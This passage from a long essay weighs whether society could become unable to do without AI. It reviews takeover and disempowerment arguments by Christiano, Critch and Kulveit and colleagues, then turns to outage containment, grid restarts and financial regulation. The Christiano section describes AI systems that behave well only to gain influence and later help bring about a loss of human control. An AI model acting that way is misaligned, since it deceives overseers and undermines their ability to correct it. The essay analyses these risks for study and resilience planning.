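Users in Italy who lost access to an AI model, and users of a model that OpenAI retired, had other ways to do the same work. A society with no such alternative could not do without an AI service if restoring or replacing it took longer than people could manage without it and nobody outside could help.

Suppose a city's tanks hold three days of clean water and an AI system runs the treatment works. If engineers can return the works to manual control in one day, the city depends on the AI but can do without it. If the engineers who knew how have retired and training new ones takes three weeks, the city cannot do without the same system.

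### Forster and Joy

E. M. Forster imagined such a society in his short story *The Machine Stops* (1909). People live alone in underground rooms, where the Machine supplies air, food, music and remote conversation. Nobody understands the whole Machine any longer. The residents complain about faults and then get used to them, until they learn that the system that makes repairs is itself broken. When the Machine stops, the people underground die, though the story suggests that some people survive on the surface, where they already lived without it.

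Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, brought the idea into the debate about real technology with *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in Wired in April 2000. He quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, who had killed three people with bombs. Kaczynski argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better. Eventually the decisions that keep society running would be too complex for people, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Joy condemned the crimes but thought the reasoning deserved an answer. He himself mainly feared technologies that can copy themselves, such as engineered organisms and tiny robots.

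### How the modern arguments work

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in *What failure looks like* (2019), starts from what machine learning does well. It can try huge numbers of strategies and keep those that score best, so it favours goals that are easy to measure. Reducing reported crime is such a goal, whereas preventing crime is much harder to measure. His argument then runs as follows:

1. Organisations give AI systems measurable stand-ins for what they want. At first, people notice when the stand-in and the real goal diverge, and they correct it.
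2. As the systems grow more complex, people can no longer make these corrections themselves. They use more automation, which also pursues measurable goals.
3. Training may produce some systems that seek influence, because behaving well is a good way to gain it. These systems remain useful for as long as that pays.
4. Society reaches a point where it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. A war, disaster or cyberattack then sets off such a failure, because each system that fails pushes others into conditions outside their training.

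People could lose control after the second step without any collapse. The third step is the most speculative, and Christiano writes that he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. This step also distinguishes his scenario from an ordinary accident, because those systems would remain afterwards. He adds that a society that stops small failures early may never get the warning of a medium-sized one. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano suggests that the work of studying a field well enough to deploy AI in it could also be automated. People now have to do that work themselves, which forces them to understand what they are handing over.

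*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes how society could become unable to do without AI even if no AI system seeks influence. In its main story, companies adopt software that manages staff and negotiates deals. The most automated companies trade fastest, increasingly with one another, until they form a "production web" that can run without anyone outside it. Goods become very cheap. Regulators cannot follow the transactions, and courts see no harm because the test in competition law is whether consumers benefit. When some people demand a shutdown, governments find that shutting the companies down would mean civil war against them and everyone who depends on them to survive. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

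In some versions of Critch's story, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate instead of falling behind. The ending stays the same because competition removes slow producers, whoever they are. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going if one person wanders off. Changing a single company would therefore achieve little. He also thinks tight coupling leads to more tight coupling, since engineers often fix the problems of one tight link by adding another.

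The owners are the weak point in Critch's story, because they also need drinking water. The story works only if they have lost control of their companies or face competition so strong that any owner who holds back loses the business.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, distinguish two ways people influence institutions. One is deliberate, such as voting or choosing what to buy. The other comes from being needed. Workers have received about 60% of US economic output for more than a century, so companies have customers with money to spend. Governments need taxpayers, and rulers need soldiers and officials, who could refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this second kind of influence matters more, and that we overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

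If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and people would have less power as customers and taxpayers. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss, in which people stay rich but have less and less influence over decisions, from an absolute one, in which they can no longer afford necessities such as land and energy.

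Their closest historical evidence is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and so depends less on taxpayers. This evidence is disputed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil tends to hinder democracy, but in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who studied countries over a much longer period, found no such general effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil states also still need people for almost everything except revenue, so they are weak evidence about a state that doesn't need people at all.

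### The steps the arguments share

Christiano, Critch, and Kulveit and colleagues disagree about whether AI systems need bad aims of their own for harm to result, but their arguments follow the same sequence. People benefit each time they delegate a task to AI, the alternatives decay, switching the AI off becomes disruptive, and people lose the ability to correct what goes wrong.

The first two steps can follow from ordinary accounting. Suppose a hospital group spends €1 million a year on a fallback, meaning the staff and equipment it needs to work without its AI tools. Without the fallback, a long outage once in 20 years would cost the group €12 million, an average of €600,000 a year, so the group saves money by dropping it. But if the outage would also cost patients and neighbouring hospitals €28 million, the total loss averages €2 million a year, and society would be better off if the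 group kept the fallback. Once several hospitals have dropped theirs, fewer companies supply the equipment and fewer colleges teach the skills, which makes a fallback more expensive for the rest.

The evidence differs greatly from step to step.

| Step | What people have observed | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating pays each time | AI support in Swedish breast screening found more cancers with much less reading work. Most executives in a four-country survey saw no effect on productivity. | That it will pay for nearly all tasks, including major decisions |
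| Alternatives decay | Studies of doctors who lost AI support conflict. Learners who used AI did worse in some short tests. | That whole professions lose the ability to work unaided |
| Switching off becomes expensive | Losing email or patient records disrupts hospitals within hours. Losing ChatGPT in 2023 had small and mixed effects. | That losing AI would be too costly for any government to accept |
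| People can no longer correct errors | Operators have missed failures of ordinary automation, as in Ohio in 2003. | That the loss spreads to most institutions and becomes permanent |

Some versions of these steps go well beyond the evidence. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) predicts that people will hand over decisions until deciding for themselves only makes their lives worse. This assumes that AI will be better than people at choosing what they should want, as well as at achieving it. Kulveit and colleagues expect alternatives to AI to decay even before it works, because nobody invests in skills that a machine may soon replace. This did not happen in radiology, an early test. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, but American hospitals continued to train them, and demand for radiologists grew.

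In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain how an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to stop an AI system, yet be unable to use them because it has no other way to provide an essential service. They add that tested fallbacks and staff who keep their skills make stopping easier. Schön and colleagues likewise list path dependence as one way AI's environmental harm could grow, because industries build their processes around AI. Their assessment draws on a literature review and six interviews, so it describes how this could happen but doesn't show how common it is.

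### How a society corrects its mistakes

Societies have feedback loops too. Customers leave a company whose products fail, and falling sales force it to improve or close. Voters remove governments, courts order compensation, and journalists expose what officials have missed. These loops follow the same steps as automatic recovery in a computer network, but people carry them out. They fail if people cannot see the error or have no alternative to switch to.

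A British case shows how slowly this can work even with simple software. From 1999, the Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, whose errors made money appear to be missing from branches. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in these branches, mostly of theft, fraud or false accounting. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the accused had little access to the system's records. Helpline staff told many of them that nobody else had the problem. The magazine Computer Weekly reported the first cases in 2009, and a group of 555 claimants won in the High Court in 2019. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024, after a television drama angered the public.

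The press, the courts and Parliament all eventually helped, but it took about 20 years. The victims could see that the figures were wrong because they knew what was in their tills. When an AI system ranks job applicants or patients, there may be no such discrepancy for anyone to notice. A rejected applicant does not know who else applied, or whether the same model also rejected them elsewhere.

Correction can also be too slow if the problem grows in the meantime. US regulators ordered mandatory standards for data centres two years after the 2024 loss of load in Virginia, and a much larger loss followed within a week of the order. If a risk doubles every 18 months and a rule takes three years, the risk will have quadrupled by the time the rule takes effect.

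Kulveit and colleagues predict that AI could weaken several of these loops together. Voters who get their news through AI systems would judge the government with the help of the technology they are supposed to control, and officials might need AI to review decisions made by other AI. AI could also strengthen correction, for example by helping a defence lawyer search years of accounting records for the pattern that the Horizon victims could not show. The outcome depends partly on who has access to the records and the tools.

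### Slow adoption, human control and resistance

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, deny that society is becoming unable to do without AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats AI as a tool like electricity or the Internet. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of new models from the development of useful products and from the spread of those products through the economy. Invention may be fast, but the spread is gradual. This is partly because companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators, according to their follow-up, Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Prospect magazine reports two of their examples. Tools to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, often failed in real hospitals, and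 self-driving cars took far longer than expected because traffic produces so many unusual situations. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes that AI will transform society "over decades".

If they are right, every step in the sequence becomes easier to resist. Engineers have time to find faults while few people depend on a system, and regulators have time to write rules. They also argue that people can and should stay in control of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. Companies have reason to keep people in control, since they lose money when their systems fail and lose customers who no longer trust them. The US adoption figures so far fit their view.

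Slow adoption does not refute the arguments, however, because none of them requires speed. Critch says his process can unfold slowly or quickly, and Kulveit and colleagues base their case on gradual change. Electricity took decades to spread, and modern cities now cannot do without it. A payment system or a cloud provider can also depend heavily on AI even when average use is low. The disagreement is therefore about whether institutions learn faster than dependence grows, and no one has measured either well.

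Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that firms will keep control merely because they can. If a company that checks every AI decision is slower than a rival that does not, it may lose its customers before the rival suffers for its errors. This is plausible in fast markets such as share trading, but less so in aviation or nuclear power, where regulators impose the same checks on everyone and an accident can destroy a company.

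Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that gradual scenarios such as the one by Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so a trend can stall or reverse. Expectations alone can change events, as when customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. People who expect AI to make them powerless might likewise act before it does.

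This fills a gap, but the scenarios contain more resistance than Jedlička's criticism suggests. Christiano expects popular movements for reform but thinks they will be badly directed. He also expects some states to slow down on AI, and thinks they will fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and expect automated surveillance to weaken it. Neither side can show how strong resistance would be. Jedlička offers historical comparisons as a guide to what might happen, without estimating how likely it is.

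### Recovery from long losses

People have depended on electricity for a century and have lived through long interruptions. The best-measured recent case is Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria cut off power to the whole island of about 3.3 million people on 20 September 2017. The utility took about 11 months to reconnect nearly all its customers. Nishant Kishore and colleagues surveyed 3,299 households for *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (2018) and found that, by the end of 2017, they had spent an average of 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone coverage.

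The society survived, but many people died. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths by February 2018, or about 0.09% of the population. The household survey estimated 4,645 over a shorter period, with a margin of error from about 800 to 8,500. Its respondents attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care. S therefore differs from person to person. A healthy family with a well can manage for months without electricity, while a patient who needs dialysis can survive for only days.

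Puerto Rico is good evidence that a modern society can lose a basic service for a long time and rebuild it. It is weaker evidence about AI, because crews, generators and equipment came from the US mainland, where the grid was working and thousands of people knew how to repair one. If a fault disabled the same AI model everywhere, there might be no unaffected region with experts to spare. But a software failure leaves power lines, pumps and hospitals standing, so people could often restart them under simpler controls if they still knew how.

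Electricity also shows that a society can be unable to do without a technology and still control it. Cities cannot function without power, but engineers understand the grid, regulators inspect it and voters can change the rules. Christiano and Kulveit and colleagues fear dependence on AI systems that nobody understands well enough to correct. The comparison with electricity therefore addresses the concern about dependence better than the concern about losing control.

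### Widespread failure and permanent failure

Sienicki and Sienicki take the risk seriously but insist that a widespread failure is not necessarily permanent. A disaster can spread through power, communications and finance and still leave enough people, knowledge and institutions to rebuild. Anyone who claims that humanity could never recover has to explain what would permanently prevent it, because a society that has not recovered after ten years may still do so later.

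They split the risk into two parts. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation that involves AI, and E a permanent loss, meaning extinction, a collapse that nobody can reverse, or a lasting loss of human influence. If Q is the probability of avoiding E after such a catastrophe, then

P(E) = P(C)(1 − Q) + P(E without C).

As an illustration, if the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and people avoid permanent loss in 99% of such cases, the chance of permanent loss through catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1%. If there is also a 1% chance that people lose influence gradually and permanently without a catastrophe, the total is 1.1%. Even perfect recovery plans would then remove only 0.1 percentage points of the risk. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates, because nobody has the data.

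The objection is strong against Christiano's scenario of sudden collapse, because he has to explain why the survivors could not rebuild, and he does so by assuming that powerful influence-seeking systems remain. It has less force against Kulveit and colleagues, who describe no disaster that would require recovery. They need to show instead that people who had lost influence could not win it back. Past societies offer little support for that, since rulers have always needed people and people have often regained rights they had lost. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI would remove this need. Their reply is conjecture because nobody can test it in advance, but for the same reason history offers limited reassurance.

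Another common answer is that institutions will adapt, as they did to aviation and nuclear power. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this as a substantial reason to be cautious about predicting catastrophe. They add that institutions can improve and still fall behind if the systems they supervise change faster.

### What it costs to refuse automation

A society could avoid dependence on AI by not using it, but that would have disadvantages too. If the result of the Swedish screening trial held elsewhere, a programme that rejected AI support to keep its radiologists independent would find about 140 fewer cancers per 100,000 women, though some of those cancers might never have caused harm. Automatic load shedding protected the Spanish and Portuguese grids in July 2021, when no person could have reacted in time. Without such controls, the grid would be easier to understand but much less reliable.

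Christiano doubts that unaided people could withstand a joint failure of automated systems without a large effort to reduce dependence on them, and says that this effort might itself be very expensive. A country that reduced its dependence alone would also have to compete with others that had not.

There are usually options between full dependence on AI and none. The city with three days of water could keep its AI system and have engineers run the treatment works by hand for a few days each year, which keeps R at one day. It could also build larger tanks to lengthen S. Both cost money every year and seem wasteful until the system fails, so a city short of money will be tempted to give them up.

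## Containing failures and restarting after them

A city with larger water tanks has more time to repair a failed treatment plant. Engineers can also limit how much of a system fails at once and plan in advance how to restart it. These techniques and nearly all the evidence for them come from ordinary computing and power engineering, so the case for applying them to AI services rests mostly on inference.

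### Partitions between parts of a system

A bulkhead contains a failure by removing the path it would spread along. Engineers build bulkheads into a service by dividing it into cells, each with its own servers, database and share of the customers. If a corrupt record disables one of ten cells, the other nine can keep serving their customers.

Cells need more spare capacity in total than one large pool, because a busy cell cannot use a quiet cell's unused capacity. Suppose a service has 1,000 requests in progress on average, the number varies at random, and the operator wants enough capacity for three standard deviations above the average. A single pool then needs capacity for about 1,095 requests. Ten cells averaging 100 requests each need capacity for 130 per cell, or 1,300 in total, which is about 19% more.

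Engineers can get more protection from the same servers by letting the groups overlap. In *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding*, the AWS engineer Colm MacCárthaigh gives an example with eight servers. If they form four fixed pairs, a customer whose requests crash servers can crash one pair and cut off the quarter of customers who use it. If each customer gets one of the 28 possible pairs, only 1 in 28 customers loses both servers. Customers who lose one server need software that switches to the other. This arrangement is less useful against a defect that appears under heavy load, because the six remaining servers each carry a third more traffic.

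Power grids can also contain a cascade of failures by separating into parts. Europe's grid did this in January 2021, although nobody had planned where it would split.

### Stopping calls, spacing retries and refusing work

A software circuit breaker protects an overloaded service from further calls by its clients. Michael Nygard popularised the idea in his 2007 book *Release It!*. The client's software counts failed calls, and after too many it stops calling the service and immediately returns an error instead. Later it sends a test call and resumes normal traffic if the test succeeds.

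In the earlier retry example, about 2,400 requests were waiting at a service that handles 1,000 a second. If breakers stopped all calls for three seconds, the service would clear the queue in 2.4 seconds and could then handle the normal 700 a second. About 2,100 requests would fail during the pause, but without it the failures would continue.

Marc Brooker of AWS warned in 2022 that breakers can turn a partial failure into a complete one. If one of ten cells is down, a breaker that counts failures across all ten may cut customers off from the nine healthy cells too. Breakers also respond only to failures that software can recognise. If an AI model returns a fluent but wrong answer, the breaker counts the call as a success and doesn't trip.

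Random delays break up the waves of retries that follow a shared fault. Suppose 2,000 clients lose their connection at the same time and all retry exactly one second later. The service needs two seconds to answer them all, so half the clients time out after one second and retry together again. If each client instead retries at a random moment within the next four seconds, about 500 requests arrive per second and the service answers them all. Engineers usually lengthen the range of possible delays after each failed attempt.

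Google lacked this protection during its June 2025 outage. According to its incident report, servers restarting in a large US region contacted the same database at once and overloaded it. Recovery there took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes, longer than elsewhere.

Spacing out retries cannot end a long overload by itself, because three attempts per request add up to the same load however far apart they are. Limiting retries can end it by reducing the number of attempts. If clients may retry only one request in ten, 700 new requests a second cause at most 770 attempts a second.

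Online services can shed load as grids do, by refusing some requests. Suppose five regions each carry 80 units of traffic and can handle 100, and that traffic from a failed region moves to the others. The table compares unlimited rerouting with a rule that each region refuses traffic above 95 units.

| Failed regions | Load on each remaining region, no limit | Load with a limit of 95 | Traffic refused under the limit |
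|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | None |
| 1 | 100 | 95 | 5% |
| 2 | 133, so these fail too | 95 | 29% |

Somebody has to decide in advance whose requests to refuse. An AI service might be able to send less urgent requests to a smaller model that needs less computing power, rather than refuse them.

### Pausing a market

Stock exchanges use trading halts to interrupt automated selling. In May 2010, prices steadied after a five-second pause. US regulators then introduced price bands for individual shares. If a share's price stays at the edge of its band, trading in it pauses for five minutes. On 24 August 2015, these rules caused nearly 1,300 pauses, mostly in exchange-traded funds, and traders who use one security's price to value another lost some of the prices they needed.

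A halt can also speed up the selling it is meant to stop. From 4 January 2016, Chinese exchanges paused trading for 15 minutes when a main share index fell by 5%, and closed for the day when it fell by 7%. The index fell by 7% that day and again on 7 January, within half an hour of the opening. Regulators then suspended the rule. Investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it begins. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a mathematical model to show that this can make reaching the limit more likely. US exchanges halted all share trading four times in March 2020 and reopened as planned each time, but nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

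### Staged changes and the last good configuration

In a staged rollout, engineers give a change to a few machines first and watch for trouble. CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 crashed computers as soon as they loaded it. If the company had started with 1% of the roughly 8.5 million machines affected, about 85,000 would have crashed and it could have stopped the rollout. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged rollouts for such updates.

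Releasing software in stages catches only defects that appear during the rollout. Microsoft released its faulty gateway software in stages over several weeks in 2026, according to ITPro, but the conditions that exposed the defect arose months later.

Engineers also keep the last configuration that worked, so they can return to it before they fully understand a fault. In the Azure outage of October 2025, Microsoft blocked further changes and reloaded the "last known good" version, ITPro reports. Automatic checks should have rejected the faulty change, but a software defect let it bypass them, according to The Federal's *Microsoft Azure cloud services restored after major outage; here’s what happened*.

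Machine learning played a small part in one such failure. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, distributed an oversized file of inputs for a model that detects bots. The file exceeded a built-in limit and crashed the software that read it, so the fault was not in the model's predictions. Cloudflare reported that its engineers replaced the file with an earlier one and restored most traffic about three hours after the failure began. It had been sending these files to its whole network every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly, so a slower rollout would have weakened the protection.

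In February 2026, a Cloudflare clean-up job read an empty value as an instruction to remove every network route of a certain type. It withdrew about 1,100 routes, a quarter of the total, before engineers reversed the change. Haranas reports that Cloudflare promised to redesign its rollback process and to watch for unusually widespread changes. Requiring a person's approval before any job could delete more than 1% of the routes would have limited the damage, whatever caused the error.

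Undoing a change usually gets harder over time, because later changes may depend on it. Returning to an earlier version of a rented AI model may be impossible, because the provider can retire it.

### Restarting without a second collapse

Engineers restore capacity in steps so that waiting traffic does not bring the service down again. In November 2026 Microsoft also limited the types of traffic that reached its recovering servers, according to Outlook India. It extended the retry period for undelivered email from 24 to 48 hours, and El Cronista reports that Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages.

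A grid without any power is harder to restart, because most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. Engineers call a restart without outside help a black start. It usually proceeds as follows:

1. A station that can start alone begins to generate. This may be a hydroelectric plant, or a gas turbine with its own diesel engine or battery.
2. Operators use its power to start a larger station.
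3. They reconnect customers in small blocks, because each block slows the generators until they increase their output. Heaters and fridges that have been off for hours all start together, so a district may need much more power than before the blackout.
4. When several of these islands are stable, operators match their frequency and voltage and join them.

After the blackout of April 2025, Spain could also draw power over lines from France and Morocco. According to ENTSO-E, Portugal's transmission grid was restored about 12 hours after the collapse and Spain's after about 16 hours.

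Grid operators need working telephones to coordinate a restart, so EU rules require their voice links to have at least 24 hours of backup power. By the end of 2026, Great Britain's grid operator must be able to restore 60% of demand within 24 hours and all of it within five days. It can rehearse only parts of the process, because a full test would require a national blackout.

### Rehearsals and deliberate faults

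Some companies cause small failures on purpose to find weaknesses before an accident exposes them. Netflix began doing this around 2010 with Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly switches off the company's servers during working hours, when engineers can respond. In later exercises, Netflix moved all its traffic out of an AWS region. When AWS had a serious failure in its Northern Virginia region in September 2015, Netflix reported only a brief disruption and credited these exercises.

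Facebook had also rehearsed the loss of whole regions before its outage of 4 October 2021. That day a maintenance command disconnected its data centres from one another and cut engineers off from the tools they normally used for repairs. Facebook's engineers wrote that the rehearsals had taught them how to restore services without a dangerous surge in load. But they had never rehearsed losing the entire network that joins the data centres.

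These accounts come from companies describing their own work, and we know of no controlled comparison between similar services with and without such tests. The method also finds only the kinds of failure that engineers choose to create. A hospital could adapt it to AI by giving staff some fictitious scans in the wrong order of urgency, as if the tool had ranked them, and counting how many of the errors staff notice.

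### What Microsoft promised after November 2026

Microsoft plans four main repairs, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026). It will change how it distributes traffic so that rerouting no longer spreads a failure, make its failure zones smaller, partition its gateway capacity, and change how Teams traffic responds to a failure.

These repairs address the spread of the failure and would not remove a hidden defect. But if Microsoft limits rerouting, users in a region with an ordinary local fault may have to wait, whereas now they usually move to healthy servers without noticing.

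Windows Central seems too optimistic in expecting that completing Microsoft's list should prevent similar outages. The gateway's existing partitions, which Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026) calls capacity units, did not contain the November failure. Rerouted traffic had also worsened the Azure outage in a different Microsoft network 13 months earlier. Microsoft could provide better evidence by deliberately overloading one of the new partitions and publishing what happened to the others.

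### Who pays for containment

Cells and load limits leave servers idle, staged rollouts delay improvements and security patches, and rehearsals take up engineers' time. These measures burden the provider every year, but its customers bear most of the loss from an outage, because cloud contracts typically refund only part of the fee.

Suppose 10,000 businesses each pay a provider €2,000 a month for email, lose €50,000 in a day-long outage, and get half their monthly fee back. The outage costs €500 million in total, of which the provider pays €10 million, or 2%. The provider would have no direct financial reason to spend €50 million on preventing the outage, although society would gain far more. Damage to its reputation adds to the provider's loss, but this is limited because customers cannot switch quickly and may expect its rivals to fail too.

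The total losses from the November outage are unknown. Morningstar DBRS, a credit rating agency, estimated insured losses at $300 million to $500 million (cited in Financial Express, 2026), which excludes customers' uninsured losses.

### What the rules require in late 2026

Financial regulators have gone furthest in supervising shared suppliers. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage technology risks, test their systems, report major incidents and keep a register of their technology contracts.

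EU supervisors use these registers to identify critical suppliers. The European Supervisory Authorities (2025) consider a supplier's importance to the financial system, the functions it supports and how easily customers could replace it. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025), from the EU's securities markets authority, names 19 suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, SAP and Bloomberg. The number was still 19 in July 2026, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026).

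A lead authority can inspect a critical supplier and fine it for withholding information, but on technical matters it can only make recommendations. Libnanews' *Banks* points out that banks remain responsible for keeping their own functions running. It also reports that the European Central Bank's supervisory priorities for 2027 to 2029 include a review of how well banks could cope without their cloud providers.

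The UK has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. Its rules came into force in January 2025 but applied to no company until the Treasury's designation of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle took effect on 13 July 2026. Five more followed on 17 November, including the payments company Form3, which runs its services on several clouds at once (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). Designated suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026).

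Exchange Online failed four months after Microsoft came under UK oversight. That is too soon to judge the regime, which covers only services that are systemically important to finance and may not include email.

Neither list includes a company whose main business is developing AI models, though Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell access to models, are on both. In July 2026 the European authorities set out how financial firms should manage risks from the most advanced AI models. This puts no new legal duties on the developers, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026). DORA affects them through their customers, whose contracts must include terms on incidents, continuity, audits and termination. In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI firms as finance uses more AI, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology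 Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

Outside finance, the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022 covers sectors such as energy, transport, health and drinking water. It gave governments until 17 July 2026 to identify the organisations that provide essential services. Once notified, most of these organisations have nine months to assess their risks and ten to begin meeting duties on preventing disruption, recovering from it and reporting it, so many of these duties will not apply until 2027. In November 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against 24 of the 27 member states for missing the deadline to write the directive into national law. Cybersecurity falls under a companion law, NIS2, which covers cloud and data-centre companies. Neither law has a category for AI model developers, though a developer that sells its models over the Internet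 might count as a cloud provider under NIS2.

### Whether outages are becoming rarer

The available outage counts show different trends because they measure different things. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, surveys their owners and operators, who judge the impact of outages themselves. In a survey with more than 800 responses, fewer operators than before reported an outage with a noticeable impact in the past three years (Uptime Institute, 2026). Uptime Institute's *Uptime Announces Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026* (2026) finds that the number of outages per site has fallen for five years in a row, though the improvement has slowed. About one in ten respondents called their last outage serious or severe.

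The total number of outages can rise even as the rate per site falls. If each year the rate drops by 5% and the number of sites grows by 10%, the total rises by 4.5% a year. Each outage may also affect more people if sites get larger.

Control Plane, which sells software for using several clouds, counts major outages at AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare. Financial Express reports that the company had recorded 18 in 2026 by 10 November and 62 since January 2020. The six years before 2026 therefore had 44, or about seven a year, which is less than half the 2026 count. The company has a commercial interest in drawing attention to outages, and its record of earlier years may be less complete. Its figure for the length of Cloudflare's February failure, 5 hours 7 minutes, is also an hour shorter than Cloudflare's own.

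DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*, which relies on a database called the Energy Incident Register, also suggests deterioration. It reports the number of incidents, not the rate per site. Growth in the number of data centres is unlikely to explain a doubling in so short a time, but more thorough reporting might.

Surveys agree more closely that outages are getting more expensive. In Uptime's 2025 survey, 57% of respondents said their latest major outage had cost more than $100,000, and one in five reported more than $1 million. According to a report by Splunk, which sells monitoring software, downtime costs at 2,000 of the world's largest companies rose by 50% in two years (cited in Millward, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)*). Inflation and business growth could explain part of such increases.

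Financial firms' reports under DORA provide some evidence of successful containment. An incident counts as major if it has a high adverse impact on the systems behind critical or important functions (National Law Review, *ESAs Publish First Report on Major ICT-Related Incidents Under DORA*, 2026). Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, and two-thirds caused little or no disruption to customers, transactions or other firms (Mondaq, *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*, 2026). About 29% began with a supplier's failure. One event can produce many reports, as the Iberian blackout did. Reporting began in 2025, so the figures cannot yet show a trend.

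Most contained failures, such as a cell that fails at night or a breaker that stops calls for ten seconds, are never publicly reported. Suppliers of computing and telecommunications account for about two-thirds of the publicly reported outages that Uptime has tracked over nine years, probably in part because their failures affect many customers and attract attention. The public record therefore makes containment look less effective than it is. It also hides warnings, because outsiders cannot distinguish a company that contains a fault every week, and may be close to a large outage, from one that rarely has a fault.
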